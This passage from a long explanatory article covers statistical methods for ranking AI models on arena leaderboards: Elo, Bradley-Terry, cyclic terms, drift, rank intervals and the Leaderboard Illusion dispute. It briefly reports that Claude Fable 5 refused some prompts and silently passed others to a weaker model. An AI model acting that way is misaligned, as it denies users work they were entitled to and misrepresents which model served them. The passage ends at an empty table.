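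These inconsistencies mostly averaged out across instructions. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models and showed it each pair of responses in both orders, the models' overall win rates contained no cycles. But the sizes of the gaps between models were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Opus. It won 72%, a difference of 33 Elo points.

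This was enough to make rankings depend on the fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues changed the opponent, on average only 61% of models kept the same rank. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, after controlling for answer length. The improvement is small, but it supports giving models a wide range of opponents.

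Newer model judges are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports inconsistency rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. An operator who adds model judges' votes to human ones should test each set separately for cycles, since position bias alone can produce cycles that people's preferences don't have.

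### Where Elo still predicts well

A wrong model can still predict well. Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets, which also covered chess, tennis and video games. They then predicted each result from earlier ones using three methods: Elo, a multidimensional Elo that can represent cycles, and a method that uses only each pair's past results against each other. The table gives average log loss for four of the datasets. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

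| Data | Results per competitor | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Each pair's own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Tang and colleagues explain these results by dividing the loss into the part that remains even with the best fixed ratings and the extra loss from having to learn those ratings from the results. A flexible method reduces the first part but increases the second, because it has more numbers to learn. For Elo with suitably shrinking steps, the average extra loss falls at least as fast as the square root of the number of competitors divided by the number of results, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

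Flexible methods therefore need both real cycles and a lot of data. Hearthstone, a card game in which the "competitors" are types of deck, has both. Arena has plenty of votes, but even with hindsight the best multidimensional fit was hardly better than the best Bradley-Terry fit. In most of the real datasets with strong cycles, the flexible methods needed around 1,000 results per competitor before they predicted better than the simple model. A category with 180 votes per model has far fewer, so the simple model is the better choice for prediction there, even if it is slightly wrong.

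Ratings can predict votes well on average and still put models in the wrong order. In Tang and colleagues' five-player example, an uneven choice of opponents badly distorts the ratings. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in creative writing is 4 points, much smaller than the typical 15-point misfit in Xing's older votes, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the top two would win more votes in a direct comparison.

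### Adding a cyclic term

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed the multidimensional Elo that Tang and colleagues later tested. In its simplest form, each model has an ordinary rating r and two further numbers, u and v:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+u_Av_B-v_Au_B)}}$$

The extra term changes sign when A and B swap places, as a lead should, but its values around a loop of models need not sum to zero. If u and v are the coordinates of an arrow for each model, A gets a bonus when B's arrow points less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three models with equal ratings and arrows of length 0.35, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the pooled cycle in which each model beats the next 52.7% of the time.

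After each vote, the system updates r as in Elo. It also moves each arrow by an amount proportional to the surprise and to the length of the opponent's arrow. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) shows that this creates feedback loops. Short arrows get small updates and can shrink towards zero, while long ones get large updates and can grow without limit.

The guide demonstrates the shrinking with two players and no ordinary ratings. Player 1 wins 60% of games, the arrows start at right angles with a length of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.9. While the arrows are short, each win multiplies their length by about 1.45 and each loss by about 0.55. Six wins and four losses therefore shorten them by about 15%, and the predicted win rate drifts towards 50% instead of 60%. At a more usual learning rate of 0.2, the arrows would still shrink if the true win rate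 were below about 52.5%. The system could therefore miss the weak cycles that seem plausible in arena votes.

The proposed repair divides each update by the combined length of the two arrows, which keeps the steps within bounds. In a simulation of three players who each beat the next 80% of the time, the repaired system approached the true win rates after about 1,000 games. The arrows have to start with random values, because the system can get stuck if they are identical. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the predictions, so two correct runs can produce different arrows, and only the predicted win rates are worth comparing.

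According to the guide, feedback is probably largely why multidimensional Elo did poorly in earlier tests. That may be true for some games, but feedback can't explain much in Tang and colleagues' Arena data, where even the best fit in hindsight gained almost nothing. An arena can also avoid the feedback by fitting the cyclic term to all the votes at once, with a prior that keeps the arrows short unless the votes support longer ones.

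Describing a cycle better still doesn't rank the models, so Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, which scores each model against a mixture of opponents chosen using game theory. Adding copies of an existing model doesn't change the result, so a developer couldn't improve a model's score by entering many copies of a rival it beats. Liu and colleagues instead look for the single order that best fits the win rates. Their method finds that order exactly when the log-odds follow the cyclic term above, but it needs votes on every pair of models.

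### What a cycle does to transfer between categories

Partial pooling carries rating gaps from one category to another, including gaps that depend on which models were paired. In the first example, the coding fit could put A 105 points above C even though C wins 60% of the votes between them. If ratings are equally spread in both categories and the skill correlation is 0.8, the model would then predict a lead of up to 84 points for A in mathematics. The covariance matrix cannot record that this lead came from an uneven choice of opponents.

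If A mostly meets the same favourable opponents in both categories, its ratings will be too high in both, and so will the estimated correlation between the two skills. Spreading votes evenly over pairs or giving less weight to very common matchups reduces this problem. An operator should also check whether rating gaps in coding depend on which opponents the models faced before using them to predict gaps in mathematics.

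A cycle that comes only from mixing categories is harmless once the categories have separate ratings. The linked ratings can represent it exactly, because two shared factors are enough to produce all three orders in the pooled example. But a low-rank fit cannot represent a cycle within coding, because it still gives each model only one coding rating. One could add a cyclic term and share it between categories, but this would help only if the same models had the same favourable matchups in each category.

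The extra term is hardly worth including for the small effects measured so far. If ratings have a spread of 80 points and a correlation of 0.8 between coding and mathematics, the gap between two models' mathematics ratings has a standard deviation of 68 points even with unlimited coding votes. An independent misfit of 15 points would raise that standard deviation only to 70.

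## Allowing for models, voters and prompts that change

Fitting one set of ratings to a year of votes assumes that January and December votes are evidence about the same ratings. This assumption fails if a developer alters a model, the public starts asking different questions, or the arena retires older opponents. Combining votes from different months can then produce apparent cycles and make an outdated rating look precise. Rating systems traditionally add uncertainty to every rating as time passes, but this suits chess players better than AI models, most of which never change after release.

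### Four kinds of change

A model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 joined Arena's leaderboards on 10 June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The share it passed on varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench, so the same name could refer to different models in different categories. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, then announced on 30 June that the US government had lifted export controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (Willison 2026). On 12 July Arena restricted the model's scores in its code, vision, document and search arenas to votes cast from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, but the cut-off matches the relaunch.

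In a similar case in 2025, Arena rated an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

Developers usually give a new version a new name, which is easier to handle. Arena listed DeepSeek V3.1 in August 2025 and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus as a separate model a month later. Reusing a name for a different version is riskier. In March 2026 Arena added a date to the name of an older grok-imagine-image model and gave the undated name to the latest version, so anyone matching old and new leaderboards by name would combine two models' histories.

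Prompts and voters change even if every model stays fixed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. In August 2025, a popular image generator nicknamed nano-banana attracted people who wanted to create images, and some of their requests went to vision models that could read images but not make them. Arena filtered out the votes on those requests. In the video arena, onlookers on Discord could once vote on other people's videos, but by March 2026 only the author of a prompt could vote.

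In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, which changed the mix again. These votes lean towards longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. They also contain no ties, because Arena drops the votes that users skip. Dropping ties produces wider rating gaps than counting them as half-wins, so a model rated mostly on the newer votes could appear further from its rivals even if its ability were the same.

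Voters may also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this using Arena models whose versions stayed fixed. If people grow equally strict about both answers, "both bad" votes become more common but the rating gaps stay the same. The gaps change only if stricter voters mark some models down more than others.

The set of opponents changes as models arrive and leave. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the ranking depends partly on which pairs meet, even with unlimited votes, because the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right. Bradley-Terry is inexact partly because some of the models are related. In 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their ratings predicted, so a 100-point lead between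 two versions behaves like a 137-point lead. A new version's rating therefore depends slightly on whether its predecessor is still in the pool, though correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order.

### How Glicko lets old evidence fade

Glicko assumes that a player's skill takes a random step each rating period, with standard deviation c, so it raises RD to √(RD² + c²t) after t idle periods, up to a maximum of 350. One way to choose c is to decide how long it takes for an old rating to become worthless. If a typical RD of 50 should grow to 350 over 100 idle periods, then

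$$c = \sqrt{\frac{350^2 - 50^2}{100}} = \sqrt{1200} \approx 34.6$$

| Idle periods | RD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 61 |
| 5 | 92 |
| 10 | 120 |
| 25 | 180 |
| 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 350 |

The same constant limits the precision of active models' ratings. Suppose a model gets 100 votes every period against evenly matched opponents with known ratings. Its RD settles at 27 points, where each period's votes remove as much variance as the drift adds, no matter how many votes the model has collected in total. Without drift, about 162 votes would give the same precision, and 10,000 would bring the RD down to 3.5.

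For a model with fixed weights, most of this extra uncertainty is spurious. Suppose two such models retire on the same day, each with an RD of 20 and independent errors, so the gap between their ratings has a standard deviation of 28 points. Ten periods later, Glicko has raised that standard deviation to 157, although neither model has changed and the old votes still measure how they compared on the prompts of the time. How they would compare on today's prompts with today's voters has become less certain.

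A change in prompts or voters also affects many models at once, but Glicko assumes that each model's rating drifts independently. Suppose A leads B by 100 points on coding prompts and trails by 60 on the rest. If coding grows from 20% to 40% of the votes, B's 28-point overall lead becomes a 3-point lead for A. Separate category ratings don't change, and an operator who wants an overall rating can combine them using a fixed mix of prompts. This doesn't correct for shifts within a category, such as a growing share of hard coding prompts, unless the operator divides the category further.

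Changes in voters' taste can also have their own parameter. If the bonus for writing an answer twice as long falls from 40 points to 10, every model that writes twice as much as its opponents loses 30 points at the same time. A style term that varies over time describes this with one changing number instead of a separate random walk for each model.

### Changes need their own covariance

With several categories, the step between periods adds a matrix instead of a single variance. Each model's covariance block S becomes S + Q, where for coding and writing

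$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} c_c^2 & \kappa\,c_c c_w \\ \kappa\,c_c c_w & c_w^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here c_c and c_w are the typical sizes of the changes in coding and writing skill, and κ is the correlation between those changes. This correlation may differ from the skill correlation ρ. Models that are good at coding may also be good at writing because large, well-trained models are good at both, but further training one model on software may improve its code and worsen its prose.

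Using ρ, the correlation between skill levels, in place of κ, the correlation between changes in skill, can move a rating in the wrong direction. Suppose a model is rated 1,560 in coding and 1,540 in writing, each with an RD of 20 and independent errors. Its developer updates it, and past updates have changed each skill by about 50 points, with κ at −0.4. The new version wins 60 of 100 coding votes against opponents rated 1,560. One Newton step raises its coding rating by 49 points and lowers its writing rating by 17, to 1,523. If the operator had used a ρ of 0.8 instead, the writing rating would have risen by 34 points, to 1,574.

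An operator can estimate Q by taking the covariance of rating changes between consecutive versions and subtracting the part due to voting noise. Minor updates and new generations probably need separate matrices, because a larger model trained from scratch is more likely to improve at everything. Few model families have enough versions for a firm estimate. Even with 20 pairs whose true ratings were known exactly, an estimate of a correlation of −0.4 would have a standard error of at least 0.17, according to the bound from Hvarfner and colleagues. Zero is a reasonable default for κ until the data clearly support another value.

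### Starting a new version from its predecessor

The updated model in the example started from its predecessor's ratings, with extra variance for the update. This gave it a prior with a standard deviation of 54 points, which is as informative as about 42 votes. A general prior with a standard deviation of 150 points is only as informative as about five votes. The starting rating should usually be higher than the predecessor's by the average gain of earlier successors, because developers seldom release a version they expect to be worse.

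Copying the predecessor's whole profile probably carries over too much, because versions of one model share only some of their strengths and weaknesses. Bakshi and colleagues' topic correlations suggest carrying over a third of the predecessor's category deviations. If those deviations are typically 67 points, this is worth about three direct votes in a category once the new model's general level is known. Voting noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true fraction may be larger. A fraction of 0.6 would be worth about 15 votes.

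The inherited rating also gives established developers an advantage, or a handicap, until direct votes correct it. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. If the starting rating in the example were 50 points too high, 1,000 votes would reduce the error to 2 points. Expert prompts make up only 5.5% of Arena's traffic, so about 55 of those votes would fall in that category, leaving an error of about 22 points there. Readers of a small category's rankings need to know that a newcomer's position still comes partly from its predecessor.

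### Filtering, smoothing and Gaussian processes

Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, describe systems such as Glicko as combining a model of how skills change and produce results with a separately chosen method of calculating with that model. The calculation can have three aims. Filtering estimates current skill from the results so far. Smoothing estimates skill at an earlier date using results from both before and after it. Parameter estimation chooses constants such as c to make the observed results as probable as possible.

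A live leaderboard needs filtering, which Glicko does. Smoothing works backwards from the final estimate, so it suits questions about the past, such as whether a model was already weaker in March. In the example with 100 votes per period and c at 34.6, smoothing reduces the standard deviation for a period in the middle of a long record from 27 to 23 points. It doesn't need the votes again, because the filter's stored results contain their information. An operator can also check Glicko's assumption that ratings drift by trying different values of c. If c = 0 predicts each next vote best, the ratings don't need drift.

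Glicko and the framework of Duffield and colleagues both assume that the next change in skill depends only on the current skill. A Gaussian process drops that assumption and gives a player's skills at any set of dates a joint normal distribution, in which a formula called a kernel sets the correlation between any two dates. Ingram used this in the 2019 tennis study. The best single kernel, Matérn 3/2, had a standard deviation of 153 Elo points and a length-scale of 1,587 days, so skills stay closely correlated for years. It implies that a typical player's rating changes by about 15 points in three months and 54 in a year. A random walk that moved 15 points in three months would move only about 29 in a year because its steps often cancel, whereas trends in the Gaussian process tend to continue.

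On the 2018 season, with all systems starting from 2016 data, the Gaussian process had a log loss of 0.634, compared with 0.637 for Glicko and 0.639 for Elo. Starting Glicko from 2002 reduced its loss to 0.635, closing most of the gap with the Gaussian process. Adding a second, more jagged kernel to the Gaussian process for short-term form didn't help.

The calculation is also slower. Ingram's program took 7.8 seconds for 5,323 matches and 56 seconds for 13,159. Its running time grows with the square of the number of matches, so the 81,150 votes in the ten-category dataset would take about 36 minutes, and 1.5 million votes would take more than eight days. Grouping votes by week would greatly reduce the time.

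An AI model's skill stays the same while its weights are fixed and jumps when the developer replaces them, so neither smooth trends nor small random steps describe it well. A better time model for a named endpoint would allow for no change in most weeks and an occasional large one. When the date of a replacement is known, an operator can start a new entry from that date, with the old one as its predecessor. Arena did something close to this with Fable 5, but it discarded the earlier votes entirely, as if they held no information about the new version. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* was meant to prevent the problem by requiring endpoints to stay static for as long as they were listed.

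### Testing for drift by refitting

An operator can check whether ratings have changed by dividing the votes at a date, fitting each part separately and comparing the results. Both fits need the same zero point, for example the average of models that have votes in both periods. For one model the standardised change is

$$z = \frac{\hat R_2 - \hat R_1}{\sqrt{se_1^2 + se_2^2}}$$

and a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if nothing changed. With n votes in each window against well-known, evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin on the change is about 963/√n points. The average model in the technical coding category has 1,273 votes, which would detect a shift of about 38 points if divided in half. In general coding, with 180 votes, the margin is 101 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point change takes about 760 votes in each window.

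Checking 30 models in ten categories requires 300 comparisons, of which about 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A joint test avoids this by combining all the changes within a category, weighted by their covariances, into one statistic.

Models with openly published weights are useful controls, provided the arena keeps running the same copy with the same settings. If one commercial model's rating falls while the controls' ratings stay level, the most likely explanation is a change at its endpoint. If the controls' ratings move as well, the prompts or voters have probably changed, and the operator can repeat the comparison with the same mix of languages, lengths and tags in both periods. The operator can rule out a change in opponents by keeping only votes against models present throughout and giving each opponent the same weight in both periods.

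### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In April 2025, a public dispute arose over how an arena chooses opponents, tests new models and retires old ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this.

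The audit measured how often each model appeared in a day's battles. The highest daily rate was 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. If votes followed those rates, a Google model would get ten times as many votes as a Reka model, and its error bars would be about a third as wide. Google would also get more prompts to learn from. The audit estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

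In its reply, the company behind Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, giving 40.9% instead. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

Developers can also raise a model's rating by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best score. Besides Meta's 27 variants in the text arena, the audit found 16 more on the vision leaderboard and ten from Google. Its simulations gave two different estimates of the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively.

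Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen. Its own simulation, started from real Arena data, showed a bias of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A direct calculation gives a similar result: if 50 equally good variants each have 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the luckiest will score about 14 points too high.

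Arena's figure covers only luck, which new votes correct, while the paper's also includes real differences between variants. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The researchers submitted their own models to test the effects of both luck and real differences. Two identical copies of one vision model scored 1,052 and 1,069, which is within the margin of error, though four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap somewhat larger than noise alone would usually produce.

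Selection bias is a greater risk for a single category. If a developer tested 50 equally good variants with 300 votes each and picked the one with the highest mathematics rating, that rating would be about 45 points too high. Collecting another 300 votes for that variant and averaging them with the first 300 would remove only about half of the error.

The audit also found that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 80% of proprietary ones. To show the possible harm, the researchers simulated battles between four models, A to D, on two tasks. B beat D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. The mix of tasks shifted towards the second over 2,000 battles. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking put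 A and D too low and B and C too high.

Separate ratings for the two tasks would remove most of this distortion, as long as preferences within each task fit the Bradley-Terry model. D's rating on the second task would then have a wide margin of error, because few of its votes came from that task. Category ratings don't help with the other problem described in the paper, that retirements could leave groups of models with few or no votes connecting them. In a seven-model simulation with sparse connections, the four weakest models were ranked in the wrong order.

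Arena promised to mark retired models, to disclose that every provider could test several variants, and to label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" tag it later adopted has no such ten-model threshold. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena publicly lists all retired models and requires at least 20% of battles to be between publicly available models. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public release will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs.

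The policy also says that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs, which is too strong. Reweighting can correct for some pairs of models meeting more often than others, but it can't supply votes for pairs that have never met or show how a retired model would do on newer prompts.

The researchers mainly demanded that Arena publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a provider can test, suggesting three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing selective publication, which rewards developers for entering many variants and hides how the rejected ones did. Arena still shares the scores of unreleased variants only with their developers, so when a new model leads in mathematics, readers can't tell how many variants its developer tested.

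## Turning ratings into ranks and testing the result

People choosing an AI model tend to look at its rank, but the error bar on a rating doesn't show how uncertain the rank is. A rank depends on how many other models are better, so it is most uncertain where many models have similar ratings. A Google model comes first in two of Arena's category tables from late 2026. In one, its rating has a margin of error of 25 points, based on 605 votes, but its possible ranks run only from 1 to 3 because few models have ratings close to it. In the other, the margin is smaller, at 19 points based on 1,022 votes, but the possible ranks run from 1 to 13.

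When many models have similar ratings, more votes narrow a model's possible ranks only slowly. On Arena's overall text leaderboard, one older Anthropic model has 194,909 votes and a margin of 3 points, but its possible ranks still run from 250 to 274. The range can be wider within a category. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports that in October 2026 the top mathematics model could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

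The error bars on ratings also depend on where the scale's zero is set, but ranks do not. Suppose two models' ratings have independent margins of 5 points relative to the average model, so the gap between them has a margin of 7. If the operator pins the scale to an old model whose margin is 12 points, each rating's margin grows to 13, but the gap's margin stays at 7.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's position when the scores are sorted, with no ties. The rank spread is a range calculated from the models' 95% rating intervals:

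- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

The top three text models in a November 2026 table show how this works.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Spread among these three | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Google) | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,516 to 1,536 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
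| B (Google) | 1,522 ± 5 | 1,517 to 1,527 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 1,505 to 1,517 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 8 |

No interval lies wholly above A's, so A's best rank is 1. The upper ends of B and C are both above A's lower end of 1,516, so A's worst rank is 3. The intervals of B and C meet at 1,517, and B's published worst rank is 3, so the two must overlap slightly before rounding. In the full table, five more models have upper ends above C's lower end, so C's worst rank is 8.

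Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser standard than requiring their rating intervals to overlap. The fourth model in the same table, rated 1,507 ± 6, has a spread of 3 to 10. It counts as tied with A because both spreads include rank 3, even though A's entire rating interval is above its own.

### Overlapping intervals and 4,350 comparisons

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is stricter than testing the gap between their ratings directly. If both ratings have the same standard error s and independent errors, their 95% intervals separate when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96 × s. The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so the gap has to exceed 2.77 times its standard error, compared with 1.96 times for a direct test at the 5% level. Two equally good models would pass the stricter test by chance 0.56% of the time.

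In the table, A leads C by 15 points with a 95% margin of 11.7, and B leads C by 11 with a margin of 7.8. Each lead would be significant if tested alone, but all three models are tied in the rank spreads. The overlap rule is less strict when one model has far fewer votes than the other. For example, with margins of 25 and 3 points, the threshold falls from 2.77 to 2.18.

Some extra strictness is needed because a leaderboard involves many comparisons. Thirty models have 435 pairwise gaps in one category and 4,350 in ten. If all the models were equally good, testing each of the 4,350 gaps separately at the 5% level would produce about 218 false differences, and the overlap rule would produce about 24.

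A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of gaps. The table shows the resulting thresholds, and its last column applies them to the earlier example of 30 evenly matched models with six votes per pair.

| Claim | Gaps | Threshold in standard errors | Margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen pair in one category | 1 | 1.96 | 72 |
| One chosen model's rank in one category | 29 | 3.13 | 115 |
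| One chosen model's rank in all ten categories | 290 | 3.76 | 138 |
| Every model's rank in one category | 435 | 3.86 | 141 |
| Every model's rank in all ten categories | 4,350 | 4.39 | 161 |

Guarding against false positives across all 4,350 comparisons widens the margin by a factor of 2.24, so keeping the original margin would take about five times as many votes. The overlap rule's threshold of 2.77 is high enough for comparing every pair among five equally uncertain models, but not among 30.

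The operator has to choose which claim to test before looking at the ratings. An operator who waits to see which model comes first and then tests only that model's rank has in effect searched the whole category, and so needs the threshold that covers every model's rank.

### Simultaneous intervals by the multiplier bootstrap

Bonferroni ignores the fact that gaps share errors. If A's rating is too high by luck, A's leads over B and C are both too large. Li and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap, which takes these correlations from the votes without refitting the ratings. For an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, the amount by which vote i moved the estimate of gap j is approximately

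$$d_{ij} = a_j^\top V x_i\,(y_i - p_i)$$

Here V is the covariance matrix of the ratings, and a_j picks out the two models in the gap. The vector x_i does the same for the two models in the vote, y_i is the result, and p_i is its predicted probability. The standard error of the gap, SE_j, is the square root of the sum of d_ij² over all votes. The bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Draw a random number ξ_i from a standard normal distribution for each vote, and use the same number for every gap.
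2. For each gap, calculate the sum of ξ_i d_ij over all votes and divide it by SE_j. Keep the largest absolute value among the gaps.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and let c be the value that 95% of the results fall below.
4. Give every gap the interval from its estimate minus c × SE_j to its estimate plus c × SE_j.

If the approximations hold, there is a 95% probability that every interval contains its true gap. Using different random numbers for different gaps would remove the correlations between them. An operator with voter records can instead draw one number per voter, which also accounts for people who vote many times.

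For 30 models with equally uncertain ratings and independent errors, the critical value c is about 3.0 when comparing one model with the other 29, and 3.75 when comparing all 435 pairs. The Bonferroni values are slightly higher, at 3.13 and 3.86. c falls further below the Bonferroni value when the rating gaps are more strongly correlated, as they are when a linked fit shares evidence across categories.

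### Rank intervals and top-K verdicts

The simultaneous intervals give each model a range of possible ranks. Suppose a category has 30 models and, based on intervals that exclude zero, four are better than X and 18 are worse. The other seven gaps are unresolved. X's best possible rank is 1 + 4 = 5, and its worst is 30 − 18 = 12.

A reader who wants a shortlist only needs to know whether X is in the top K. It is in if its worst rank is K or better, out if its best rank is worse than K, and unresolved otherwise. X is therefore in the top 15 and outside the top three, but its place in the top ten is unresolved. Whether a model is in the top K can be clear even when its exact rank is not, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's place in the top ten for mathematics.

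Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use a different correction, the Holm procedure, in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. It tests a model's clearest gap at the Bonferroni level and relaxes the threshold slightly each time a gap passes. They applied it to the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles in the 140k dataset. The rank intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for about half of the models and were wider for the rest. Arena's simpler rule is therefore a reasonable guide, but it makes some ranks look more certain than they are. The Holm intervals guarantee 95% coverage only for each model separately, so the guarantee doesn't cover a model chosen because it ranks first.

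Bootstrap rank intervals, which come from resampling the votes and recording how a model's rank varies, are unreliable. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, 95% intervals had 98% coverage when every model had a different true score, but only 66% when some true scores were tied. A tied model's interval has to contain every rank that the tied group occupies, but a model that was lucky in the original data is also lucky in most resamples, so its interval tends to leave out the group's lower ranks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using any bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations.

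*SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, reports bootstrap rank intervals for 11 competitors, each a model combined with the program that runs it. No two neighbours in the ranking are distinguishable, but some competitors further apart are. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has an interval of 1 to 6 with one program and 7 to 9 with another. Given the problem with ties, the exact limits of these intervals are less trustworthy than the broad separation between them.

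A user whose task fits none of the categories can combine a model's rank intervals from all of them. Neuhof and Benjamini show how to do this, assuming the new task resembles a random draw from the same source as the old ones. With ten categories and a 95% interval in each, the range from the best to the worst rank in any of the intervals has at least a 77% chance of containing the model's rank on the new task. Guaranteeing 90% would take more categories.

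### Testing a linked system on votes it has not seen

Rank intervals computed with correct formulas are still unreliable if the model of the votes is bad. An operator who links categories should compare three fits on the same held-out votes: one overall rating per model, separate ratings for each category, and linked ratings. For a fair comparison, the separate fits need a sensible prior. Votes from the same conversation share context, so they should all go in either the training set or the held-out set.

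Log loss shows which fit predicts best. Suppose one fit has the right rating gaps and another is typically off by 50 points. For closely matched models, their log losses differ by only about 0.01 per vote on average, while the difference on individual votes has a standard deviation of 0.14. It therefore takes about 1,500 held-out votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the better fit, or about 9,500 if the typical error is 20 points.

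Small categories don't have that many votes. Cross-validation, in which each vote is held out once, makes better use of the votes they have. But even then, the 2,699 general coding votes are only enough to reliably detect errors of about 37 points or more. All 81,150 votes are enough to detect errors of about 7 points, so the comparison across all categories is much more informative than the result in any one category.

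Calibration is a separate check because a fit can rank the models well and still exaggerate the gaps between their ratings. The operator groups the held-out votes by predicted probability and compares each group's predictions with its results. If models with a predicted 70% chance of winning do so only 62% of the time, the fitted gaps are too wide and should shrink by about 40%. The predictions have to average over the uncertainty in the ratings, and the test has to handle ties the same way the fit does.

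The most direct test of borrowing is to hide nearly all of one category's votes. For example, an operator could keep 5% of the mathematics votes, fit the ratings to those and every vote from the other categories, and predict the hidden votes. The estimate of the skill correlation must not use the hidden votes either. If the linked fit predicts no better than the overall rating, the benefit comes from general skill and not from relationships between particular categories. Hiding one model's mathematics votes while keeping the other models' votes tests the harder case of a newly released model.

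The same hidden votes can check coverage. Let R̂ be a model's predicted rating with standard deviation SD, and let R̂_h be its rating from the hidden votes alone with standard error SE. After putting both on the same zero point, calculate

$$z = \frac{\hat R_h - \hat R}{\sqrt{SD^2 + SE^2}}$$

About 95% of these values should lie between −1.96 and 1.96. If the predicted rating is 1,540 with a standard deviation of 70, and the rating from the hidden votes is 1,460 with a standard error of 20, the 80-point miss gives a z of −1.1, which is unremarkable. Of 300 ratings, about 285 should fall within the limits. Fewer than 277 would be unlikely if the errors were independent, but errors within a category are partly shared.

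Simulated votes allow a stricter check because the true ranks are known. In Li and colleagues' simulation of 50 models in 50 categories, with 16,000 votes, the low-rank fit's 95% rank intervals contained the true rank every time, so they were wider than necessary. They were still narrow enough to determine correctly whether a model was in the top ten in 29% of cases, compared with 8% for separate fits. The simulation confirms the calculations but not the assumption that a few factors describe real skills.

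The operator should separately test specialists, such as models that are much better at coding than at mathematics. With 30 models, 95% coverage allows one or two misses, and every miss could be a specialist. The operator should identify specialists from the training votes or from developers' descriptions of their models. Choosing them from the hidden votes would select models that were merely lucky in one category, which would make the linked fit look worse than it is.

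Finally, the operator should fit the ratings to votes up to a cutoff date and predict the following month's votes. If a linked fit does well on randomly chosen votes but badly on later ones, the models, voters or prompts have probably changed, and refitting by period can help identify the change.

### How few votes can change a ranking

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Refitting confirmed every reported change, but the search could have missed a smaller set of votes.

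| Data | Votes or matches removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
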